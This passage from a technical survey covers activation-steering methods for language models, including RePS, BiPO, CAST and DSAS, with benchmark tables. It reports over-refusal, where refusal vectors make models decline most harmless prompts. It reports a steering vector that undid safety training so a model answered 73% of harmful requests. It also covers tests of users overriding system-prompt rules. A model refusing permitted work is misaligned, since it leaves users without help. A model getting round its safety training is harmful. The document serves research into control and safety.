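| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
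| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

In the prompting row, another language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. No method that edits activations matched prompting. The classifier's weights detect concepts almost as well as anything in the table but hardly steer the model at all, so a direction that separates texts well can still steer poorly when added.

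The sparse autoencoder scores are low partly because the labels are often shallow or wrong. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a later result of 0.546 on the 9B model at layer 20, obtained by selecting the features more carefully. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### Language-modelling loss

The supervised steering vector, last in the table, uses the most obvious loss. It adds v to every token and maximises the probability of the answers that contain the concept:

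L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y; h + v)

Here x is the instruction, y is the answer and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. This is the usual fine-tuning loss, applied to a single vector.

Its near-zero scores are weak evidence against the loss itself. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss and scored between 0.568 and 0.788 on the same four sets. Zhengxuan Wu is the first author of both papers. The main change was to multiply v by a random strength during training, drawn from the even numbers from 2 to 20 for the Gemma 2 models.

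With a fixed strength of 1, the vector has to grow until it is large enough relative to the activation to have an effect, which takes many steps at a normal learning rate. The learned vectors had norms of about 20 to 30, and Wu, Yu and colleagues chose the strengths so that the strength times the vector's norm roughly matched the activation's norm. Random strengths also made the results vary much less between training settings, and they help prepare the vector for the test, which uses 14 strengths.

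### ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, solves the length problem differently. It uses one direction w, of length 1, both to detect the concept and to produce it. For each token, it computes a reading

a = max(h·w, 0)

and then adds w to every token, multiplied by the average of the k largest readings in the text. The loss is the language-modelling loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the remaining readings.

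Suppose k = 2 and a four-token text has readings of 0, 3, 1 and 5. The two largest average 4, so the method adds 4w to every token. The penalty applies to the sum of the other two, 0 + 1 = 1, which encourages a w that gives high readings on a few tokens and readings near zero on the rest. Because h·w grows with the length of h, the added vector also gets a suitable size without tuning.

After training, ReFT-r1 works like any other steering vector, with a coefficient chosen for each concept. It scored two to three times as high as the difference of means on all four sets. It scored close to prompting on the 2B model at layer 10 (0.633 against 0.698), but far lower than prompting on the 9B model.

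### BiPO: preferring one answer to another

The language-modelling loss depends only on the probability of the desired answer. A preference loss compares that answer with an undesired answer to the same question, so promoting features that both answers share, such as their topic, reduces the loss less.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as Bi-directional Preference Optimization, or BiPO, in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. They started from a weakness in Contrastive Activation Addition, which takes its vector from activations at an answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues had found that Llama 2 typically justifies a letter it is forced to give, but Cao and colleagues found many cases where it does not, especially when the letter stands for something unethical. In one case, they forced the letter for secretly keeping a buried gold deposit and added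 the wealth-seeking vector, but the model went on to recommend honesty, so the activation at that letter evidently did not represent an intention to keep the gold.

BiPO adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a common way of fine-tuning models on pairs of better and worse answers. Let r_T be the answer that shows the target behaviour and r_O the opposite one. The loss is

L = −log σ( dβ [ log p_dv(r_T) / p(r_T) − log p_dv(r_O) / p(r_O) ] )

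where each log applies to the whole fraction, p_dv is the probability with dv added to the stream, p is the probability in the unedited model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The number d is +1 or −1 at random. When d = +1, training makes the target answer more likely relative to the opposite one. When d = −1, the vector is subtracted and the preference reverses, so a single vector learns to work in both directions. The constant β, usually 0.1, controls how far the steered model moves from the unedited one, which serves as the reference.

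GPT-4 rated power-seeking in Llama 2 7B's free-text output at 1.20, 1.67 and 2.38 out of 4 for coefficients −1, 0 and +1. Wealth-seeking ratings rose less, from 1.25 to 1.46 to 1.89. MMLU accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unsteered model's 45.9%. Adding a vector trained for compliance also counteracted safety training, and the model answered 73% of a set of harmful requests. It answered none without steering or with Contrastive Activation Addition.

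BiPO's record on newer models is mixed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to make Llama 3.1 8B and 70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and found that middle layers worked best. Turner and Kurzeja tried a version of BiPO on Google's Gemini 1.5. On the first release, it raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. On the second, prompting had improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and Turner and Kurzeja ended the project.

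On AxBench, BiPO vectors scored only 0.173 to 0.217. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the reference model causes the low scores. The unedited model is very unlikely to mention casinos in an answer about finance, for example, and a loss that keeps the model close to its normal behaviour works against such a change. But their BiPO vectors were also trained at a fixed strength of 1, while the language-modelling vectors were trained at random strengths of up to 20. Training with the language-modelling loss had already failed at a fixed strength, so the comparison doesn't show how much of BiPO's failure comes from the reference model.

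### RePS

Wu, Yu and colleagues developed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) to replace BiPO. It trains on 72 pairs of answers per concept. Each pair responds to one instruction x, with a steered answer y_c that contains the concept and an ordinary answer y. For example, when the instruction is "What is a fixed asset in finance?" and the concept is about biochemical compounds, the steered answer likens assets to proteins and enzymes, and the ordinary answer gives the textbook definition.

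RePS makes two comparisons per pair. For the first, it adds αv to the stream with a random positive α, and the steered answer should win:

Δ⁺ = (w⁺ / |y_c|) log p₊(y_c) − (1 / |y|) log p₊(y)

For the second, it removes the concept from the stream, and the ordinary answer should win:

Δ⁻ = (w⁻ / |y|) log p₀(y) − (1 / |y_c|) log p₀(y_c)

Here p₊ is the probability with the vector added, p₀ is the probability with the concept removed, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. The loss is

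L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens keeps a shorter answer from scoring higher just because its probability is a product of fewer terms. This length normalisation comes from SimPO, an earlier preference loss that doesn't use a reference model.

The weights w⁺ and w⁻ give more importance to a winning answer that the unedited model finds unlikely:

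w⁺ = max( log p(y) − log p(y_c), 1 )

w⁻ = max( log p(y_c) − log p(y), 1 )

The steered answer is nearly always the less likely one, so w⁺ is usually large and w⁻ is usually 1. The name "reference-free" is slightly misleading because RePS still uses the unedited model to set the weights, though it doesn't penalise the steered model for moving away from the unedited one.

To remove the concept, RePS takes out the activation's component along v, but only if that component is positive:

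h₀ = h − (max(h·v, 0) / ‖v‖²) v

This is directional ablation with a one-sided condition. With v = (2, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but (−3, 4) stays the same because it already points away from the concept. BiPO instead assumes that subtracting the vector should produce the opposite behaviour, which makes sense for power-seeking but not for a concept like casinos, which has no opposite.

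### One training pair in numbers

Suppose the steered answer has 10 tokens and the ordinary answer has 5. Real answers are much longer, but short ones keep the numbers small. The table gives invented log-probabilities for each whole answer.

| State of the model | Steered answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −12 | −5 |
| Vector added | −8 | −7 |
| Concept removed | −15 | −5 |

The weights are w⁺ = −5 + 12 = 7 and w⁻ = 1. The two differences are

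Δ⁺ = 7 × (−8/10) − (−7/5) = −5.6 + 1.4 = −4.2

Δ⁻ = 1 × (−5/5) − (−15/10) = −1 + 1.5 = 0.5

They contribute 4.21 and 0.47 to the loss, so most of the remaining pressure is on making the steered answer more likely.

With the vector added, the ordinary answer still has the higher total log-probability (−7 against −8), but the steered answer has the higher average per token (−0.8 against −1.4). Without the weight, Δ⁺ would be 0.6, and training would treat the preference as largely satisfied. With the weight, Δ⁺ reaches zero only when the steered answer averages −0.2 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 82%.

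For the same pair, BiPO with d = +1 gives 0.1 × [(−8 + 12) − (−7 + 5)] = 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. BiPO gives equal weight to raising the steered answer's log-probability and lowering the ordinary answer's. RePS weights the increase by 7/10 per unit and the decrease by 1/5, a ratio of 3.5 to 1.

Because w⁺ is computed by comparing whole answers, it can reach the hundreds for a pair of hundred-token answers. The ordinary answer then has little effect on the loss, and the positive half of RePS becomes close to a language-modelling loss on the steered answer. This may explain why Wu, Yu and colleagues found high cosine similarities between the vectors that the two losses produce for the same concept. At excessive strengths, however, the RePS vectors tend to produce coherent fragments of sentences, while the language-modelling vectors produce repeated words.

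### Steering scores from 2B to 27B

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the objectives on the four AxBench sets and on 100 concepts with two Gemma 3 models.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
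| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, language-modelling loss | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, language-modelling loss | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The RePS vector scores higher than prompting on only one set, the 2B model at layer 10. Prompting scores higher on all the others, by 0.18 on the 9B model at layer 20 and by 0.28 on the 27B model. RePS is still a large improvement over the difference of means, which scored 0.158 to 0.322 on the 2B and 9B sets.

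Most of that improvement comes from training the vector with random strengths rather than from the preference loss. RePS scores 14% higher than the language-modelling loss on the 2B model at layer 10 and 13% higher on the 9B model at layer 20, but only 1% higher at 12B and 3% at 27B. The researchers suggest that a longer search for settings on the larger models, 168 runs instead of 72, helped every method. They trained each final vector only once. When they repeated runs on the three concepts used for tuning, the best score varied by up to 0.05. An average over 100 concepts should be more stable, but the gain of 0.011 at 12B is still too small to count as an improvement. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of loss, since the RePS vector scored 0.27 lower at layer 31 of the 9B model than at layer 20.

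The table's scores are also comparable only within each Gemma generation, because the tests changed between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The apparent steady improvement in steering with model size may therefore partly reflect those changes. Gemma 3 could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128, and its vectors were trained on better data. In the original data, vectors for mathematical concepts were trained on maths problems but tested on everyday instructions.

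LoRA and LoReFT have more parameters than a single vector. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and LoReFT applies a similar low-rank change to the activations of some prompt tokens. With RePS, both beat prompting on the 2B model. On the Gemma 3 models they did worse than the single vector, and at 12B LoReFT did worse with RePS than with the language-modelling loss. The LoReFT scores at 27B are unreliable because the researchers could not run a proper search for its settings at that size.

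Training one concept takes five to eight minutes. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) trained refusal vectors with both losses and found that training on only the first 64 tokens of each answer worked much better than using all 512. RePS vectors scored higher when training left out the end-of-answer marker, but Wu, Yu and colleagues did not adopt this change because they suspected that the judge simply gives longer answers higher scores.

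### Broad traits and exact wording

The difference of means does much better on other tests than on AxBench. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with RePS on personality, sentiment and language style, with each target set at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broad target is to sound enthusiastic, the middle one is to use celebratory emphasis, and the exact one is to include the word "hooray". The score is again a harmonic mean of concept, instruction and fluency, but it runs from 0 to 4.

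Across all targets on Gemma 2 9B, RePS scored 2.56 and the difference of means scored 1.98. The table splits the results by degree of detail to show where the gap comes from.

| Model | Broad and middle: difference of means | Broad and middle: RePS | Exact: difference of means | Exact: RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

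Training brought almost no improvement for broad traits and general manner. For exact wording, the difference of means failed completely and RePS worked some of the time. A plain prompt scored about 3.1 on Gemma for both kinds of target. These results help to explain the large gap on AxBench, whose concepts come from sparse autoencoder labels that tend to describe particular words and topics.

In a second comparison, training the vector helped on one model but not on another. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and measured how strongly the trait appeared when coherence was 80 out of 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means scored 50 out of 100 and a vector trained with the language-modelling loss scored 88. On Qwen2.5 7B, the difference of means scored slightly higher, at 75 against 70. For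 a broad trait, it makes sense to try the difference of means first and train a vector only if the result is too weak.

### Suppression

A vector trained to introduce a concept can also suppress it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with instructions that a language model had rewritten to ask for the concept. To score suppression, they replaced the concept rating c with 2 − c and left the rest of the score unchanged. RePS trains with the nulling step above, but in these tests they applied the vector with a negative coefficient instead. They compared this with a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept.

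| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting is best on every set. RePS is slightly worse than the language-modelling loss on the Gemma 2 models and about 10% better on the Gemma 3 ones.

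The ranking changes when the user tells the model to ignore its system prompt. The researchers tested this with 20 simple rules, such as not using emojis or not answering in Spanish, which a program can mostly check. The table shows the scores with and without the user's attempt to override the rules.

| Method | 12B, ordinary | 12B, override | 27B, ordinary | 27B, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
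| System prompt before the user's message | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

In the 27B model, the override attempt lowered the usual system prompt's score by 64% and the RePS vector's by 24%. Overriding the system prompt was easier in larger models, presumably because they follow all instructions better, including the user's. A prompt can't turn off the subtraction of a vector, but it can still push the activations back towards the concept.

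This test favoured the vectors from the start, because they were already ahead on these 20 rules without any override, which was not the case for the AxBench concepts in the previous table. At 27B the two losses give nearly the same score, which suggests that the robustness comes from steering itself, with little contribution from RePS. The vectors worked well for rules about language, emojis and exclamation marks, and poorly for rules about the passive voice, the past tense and paragraph breaks.

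Against another kind of attack, which used very long prompts, the RePS vector did much better on the 12B model than a system prompt placed before the user's message, and about as well as one placed after it. However, the model often repeated the system prompt to the user when it was placed after the message.

### Learning the strength and editing fewer tokens

Newer work has changed what is learned and where the vector is applied. RePS still needs a search over strengths for every concept, which means generating and judging more than a hundred answers. Bao and colleagues removed the search by learning the strength α together with the vector v.

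The difficulty is that the two interact. One training step changes the product αv by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

and all three terms should stay at a moderate size however wide the model is. Bao and colleagues show that this requires the two learning rates to scale inversely. In the version they use, α starts at a multiple of √n and each entry of v starts near 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in an activation. The learning rates follow the same pattern. For n = 2,500, that means α on the order of 50 and entries of v on the order of 0.02. The researchers still tune the constants, but only once for each layer of a model.

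They also edited only four prompt tokens, the first two and the last two, and no tokens in the answer. The edit still affects the answer through the stored attention keys and values. The table gives AxBench scores, with the Qwen results based on 100 concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
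| Preference loss, learned strength, all tokens | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference loss, learned strength, four tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Language-modelling loss, learned strength, four tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

Learning the strength removes the need to search for it, and changes the score little, raising it slightly on two of the models and lowering it slightly on the third. Editing four tokens improves the score more clearly, and on Qwen a single vector then scores slightly higher than prompting. With both changes, even training with the language-modelling loss works about as well as RePS on the Gemma models and better on Qwen.

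The more important difference is how much the vectors damage other abilities. On a short version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gemma 2 9B scores 93% without steering. Its score fell to 4% with a preference-trained vector on every token, 67% with one on four tokens, and 89% with a prompt asking for the same concept. For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 97%, 7%, 79% and 93%. This damage doesn't show up in AxBench's own instruction and fluency ratings, because relevant and fluent text can still contain wrong arithmetic. Reducing the strength of the all-token vectors to 80% or 50% did not solve the problem.

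Editing fewer tokens has drawbacks too. When a prompt asked the model to leave the concept out, the all-token preference vectors at full strength were the hardest to override. On the Gemma models, the four-token vectors steered less well than the all-token ones in the maths test, where prompts are about a thousand tokens long.

Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the preference loss with one that trains the vector to imitate the effect of a prompt. They recorded how a prompt that asks for a behaviour changes the activations, then minimised the squared difference between that change and the one the vector produces without the prompt, at the edited layer and all later ones. They found that prompting changes some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. One version of their method therefore computes a separate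 strength for each token from its activation.

At a single layer, imitation does not clearly improve on RePS. On the 9B model, a vector with constant strength scored 0.903 against 0.892 for RePS, but the same method scored 0.311 on the 2B model at layer 20, where RePS scored 0.606. The best single-layer result on that 2B set, 0.618, came from combining token-specific strengths with the language-modelling loss, but this combination scored only 0.667 on the 9B model.

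Steering every layer at once worked much better. This method, trained by imitation with a separate strength for each token, scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. It beat prompting by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. Most of the gain over RePS came from using all the layers, since constant strengths at every layer reached 0.783 and 1.053.

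## Steering only when the input calls for it

A steering vector acts on every input, including those the model would have handled well without it. A refusal vector makes the model almost useless, because the model then refuses most harmless prompts too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added one to Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. Refusals rose from 19.3% to 98.0% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 91.8% on harmless ones.

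Steering can cause unwanted refusals even when its goal isn't refusal. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that steering Llama 2 7B towards truthfulness with fixed directions increased the share of true answers, but 31% of all answers were then refusals. Lowering the steering coefficient α reduces wanted refusals along with unwanted ones, so it doesn't solve the problem. The alternative is a gate, which, like dynamic scaling, uses the current activation to set whether or how strongly to steer.

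### Conditional Activation Steering

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), a method by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, uses two vectors, each with its own training data. The condition vector c detects a kind of input, and the steering vector v changes the model's behaviour.

1. Collect data for the behaviour. The researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 100 refusing openings, such as "Sorry I can't", and 100 complying ones. This gave 10,000 contrast pairs.
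2. Collect data for the condition. A language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts as variations on questions from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harmful request. The harmless examples were random Alpaca instructions.
3. At each layer, average the activations over the opening's tokens for v, or over the whole prompt for c. Subtract the overall mean from these averages and take the first principal component.
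4. Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts.
5. When a new prompt arrives, compare its activation with c at the chosen layer. If the condition holds, add αv at later layers on every pass that follows.

The PCA runs on both groups together, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove the difference between them. But the first component could reflect topic or length instead of harmfulness. Step 4 guards against this, because a poor condition vector won't separate the two groups at any threshold. The search covers the first half of the layers and maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of triggers that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that trigger the gate).

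The edit is

h′ = h + f(s) αv

where s is the similarity between the prompt's activation and its projection onto c, and f(s) is 1 if s is above the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In Hermes 2 Pro the check takes place at layer 7, and the edit at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 with α = 1.7. CAST computes a separate v for each of these layers. The check happens only once, while the model processes the prompt, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of generating an answer.

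### What the similarity measures

The projection of h onto c is (h·c / c·c) c, and its length is |h·c| / ‖c‖. The cosine similarity between h and this projection is therefore

s = [(h·c)² / (c·c)] / [‖h‖ |h·c| / ‖c‖] = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The value s is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. For c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have s = 0.6, although their components along c have opposite signs. The sign is lost because the projection of h onto c always lies on the same side as h.

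The score only measures how close an activation is to the line through c, and harmful prompts may be closer to that line or further from it. Suppose all activations have about the same length, and harmful ones have a component of 6 along c while harmless ones have 4. Harmful prompts then have the higher score, so the rule should be s > θ. If the components are −4 and −6, the difference between the groups is the same but harmful prompts have the lower score, so the rule must be s < θ. If they are 1 and −1, the scores are equal and no threshold works, though the ordinary cosine would separate the groups. Any of these can occur, because CAST subtracts the mean when it computes c but measures the similarity from zero.

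In practice, CAST compares h with tanh(proj_c h), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues found more predictable. The tanh function acts on each entry separately, barely changing numbers near zero and squashing large ones towards 1 or −1, so a few very large entries can't dominate the projection. It also makes the score depend on the activation's length. For h = (3, 4) and c = (2, 1), the absolute cosine without tanh is 0.89. With tanh, the projection (4, 2) becomes (0.999, 0.964), and the similarity rises to 0.99. For an activation a tenth as long, the similarity with tanh is 0.90. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), h and −h still get the same score.

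### Two prompts and one threshold

For Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose the rule s < 0.048. In an invented example, a request to mock a classmate's religion scores 0.03 and a request for a list of world religions scores 0.06, so only the first meets the rule.

| Prompt | Score s | Angle to the line through c | Is s < 0.048? | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock a classmate's religion | 0.03 | 88.3° | Yes | h + 1.7v |
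| List world religions | 0.06 | 86.6° | No | None |

Without the tanh, a threshold of 0.048 corresponds to an angle of 87.2 degrees. Both activations are nearly perpendicular to c, and their angles to it differ by less than two degrees, yet the model refuses one request and answers the other. Raising θ to 0.065 would make the model refuse both requests, and lowering it to 0.025 would make it answer both.

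### Results on seven models

The test used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered, always steered, CAST | Harmless: unsteered, always steered, CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8, 100.0, 90.7 | 0.0, 96.4, 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7, 84.4, 86.7 | 3.0, 80.6, 3.2 |
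| OLMo 7B | 53.1, 93.3, 86.2 | 5.2, 89.6, 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3, 98.0, 83.3 | 1.0, 91.8, 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8, 99.1, 83.3 | 2.4, 98.6, 3.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8, 99.3, 88.2 | 0.2, 94.8, 6.8 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2, 77.1, 69.8 | 0.6, 46.0, 1.8 |

CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. The small Qwen model's rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0.0% to 2.2% on harmless ones, and OLMo's rose from 53.1% to 86.2% and from 5.2% to 6.0%. For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, whose developers trained it for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

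CAST's gate missed roughly 15% of harmful prompts in Hermes, judging by the difference in refusal rates between constant steering and CAST. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen refused fewer harmful prompts under constant steering than under CAST, so the vector must have prevented some refusals that the model would have made on its own.

This was an easy test for the gate, which could succeed partly by recognising the style of a dataset. The harmful training prompts were variations on Sorry-Bench questions, and the harmful test prompts came from the same benchmark. All the harmless prompts, in training and testing, came from Alpaca. The refusal count is also loose, because it includes any answer with a word like "illegal", "harm" or "consequences", which a model may well use while complying with a harmful request.

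Even a low rate of false refusals matters when most requests are harmless. If 1% of requests are harmful, then out of 10,000 requests Hermes with CAST would refuse 83 of the 100 harmful ones and 238 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes, though the model would have made 99 of those mistakes without steering. An F1 score computed on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't show this, so an operator should choose the threshold by its false-trigger rate on ordinary traffic.

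In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reran CAST on six Llama and Gemma models and five categories of request, as a baseline for their own weight-editing method. The results varied widely. On crime planning, CAST worked well in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. Llama 3.2 1B refused 65.4% and 48.6%, the same rates as under constant steering, so the gate apparently fired on every prompt. On sexual content, Llama 3.2 3B refused only 9.8% of the target prompts, which suggests that the gate hardly fired.

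### Rules made of several conditions

Because the condition and the behaviour have separate vectors, an operator can combine conditions into rules. Lee, Padhi and colleagues built condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. GPT-4o rewrote Alpaca instructions to fit each category while keeping the sentence structure similar. For example, a request for three adjectives describing a day became a request for three actions for a heist. This test is harder than the first because sentence structure provides fewer clues to the category.

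Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison. In Hermes 2 Pro, a rule to refuse hate speech or requests for legal opinions is

refuse if s_hate > 0.029 at layer 7, or s_legal < 0.021 at layer 4

Under an "or" rule, a prompt that meets either condition triggers the refusal vector. The researchers used such rules to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse legal and health questions while still answering ordinary ones. But errors accumulate as a rule gains conditions. If an "or" rule has five conditions, and each independently misfires on 2% of harmless prompts, the model refuses 9.6% of them.

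Subtracting the refusal vector v removes refusals for a chosen category. But when the researchers removed refusals for some categories and added them for others in the same model, the added refusals became less reliable. They attribute this to conflicts between the conditions. If a prompt triggers both rules, the two edits partly cancel. For example, the settings for Llama 3.1 add 1.7v at layers 17 to 24 and subtract v at layers 14 to 28. If both edits use the same vector, the net change is only 0.7v at layers 17 to 24, and −v at layers 14 to 16 and 25 to 28. Explicitly giving one rule priority over the other would avoid this cancellation.

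Reversing the gate's comparison applies steering to every input outside a category. A rule such as "if the input is not about health, refuse" limits a general model to health questions without requiring data on the topics it should refuse. The rule also worked on four categories not used to build the vectors, including gambling and malware.

With CAST, a model confined to hate speech prompts refused other requests more reliably than one confined to legal opinions. The method worked better for categories whose prompts were farther from the others in a sentence-embedding model. The gate compares only one number with a threshold, so if questions about crime or money produce activations close to those for legal questions, it lets many of them through. Moving the threshold to exclude them also excludes some genuine legal questions. In most categories, CAST still did better than a prompt telling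 the model to answer only the permitted kind of request.

Even when the gate fires correctly, the refusal vector may fail to stop the model from answering a harmless but off-topic question. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but that even a subspace of five directions failed to capture the full range of refusals in general contexts. Declining an off-topic question seems closer to these general refusals than to safety refusals.

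### A graded gate for every token

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision per prompt. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), first released in December 2025, sets a strength between 0 and 1 for every token at every steered layer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, define the edit as

h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

where T is any steering method and g is the gate. If T adds αv, this simplifies to h′ = h + g(h) αv. With α = 2, a token with g = 0.9 receives 1.8v and a token with g = 0.05 receives 0.1v.

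The gate is a logistic classifier with one set of weights per layer:

g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

The classifier learns from 32 texts that show the unwanted behaviour and 32 control texts that steering should leave alone. It trains on the average activation of each text, because nobody has labelled which tokens are toxic, but at run time it scores each token separately. Before training, PCA reduces the activations to five dimensions, since a classifier with thousands of inputs could separate 64 examples by chance.

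The control texts don't have to resemble the behaviour that steering aims for. In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. The control texts were sentences of similar form on other subjects, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat. Without a gate, three steering methods each made the model follow the opening of a fairy tale with unrelated text, which in two cases was about programming. With the gate, the model continued the story even at twice the steering strength.

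The main test measured how often models produced toxic text in response to prompts designed to elicit it. For each method, the table shows the lowest toxicity it reached at any steering strength that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. LinEAS learns a multiplier and an offset for each entry of the activation.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
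|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

Adding the gate lowered toxicity in every case, and the advantage held over most of the range of strengths. But on Gemma 2, the gated method CAST did much worse than adding a vector to every token. Its gate's best F1 score was 73%, while a gate that always fires would score 67% on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The gate rarely fired on the test prompts, so increasing the strength had little effect.

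DSAS's gate also makes mistakes, and it classified only 76% to 80% of 600 unseen comments correctly. Its confidence was accurate, however. The predicted and actual shares of toxic comments differed by an average of 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points. When the gate is uncertain, DSAS therefore steers at medium strength instead of wrongly applying full steering or none. If the training data contain no useful signal, g stays near 0.5 everywhere, and DSAS becomes ordinary steering at half strength.

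The gate also locates toxic words to some extent. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared its values with human markings of toxic words in 2,000 online comments. Within toxic comments, a marked token had a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a random gate. Some steering is still applied to harmless words in the same sentence.

The gate was also trained together with LinEAS. Without a penalty for changing the control texts, it learned to stay near 1 for all inputs. With the penalty, joint training lowered toxicity on Gemma 2 from 2.3% to 0.9% in the better of two versions, but did not improve results on either Qwen model in the table.

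### Gating single entries

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, go one step further and decide separately for each entry of the activation. Once the gate of CAST or DSAS opens, it admits the whole steering vector. Some entries carry no information about toxicity, and others may already have a typical non-toxic value. Changing either kind moves the activation without reducing toxicity. GAPS adds two more gates:

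h′ = h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and each entry of the two masks is 0 or 1.

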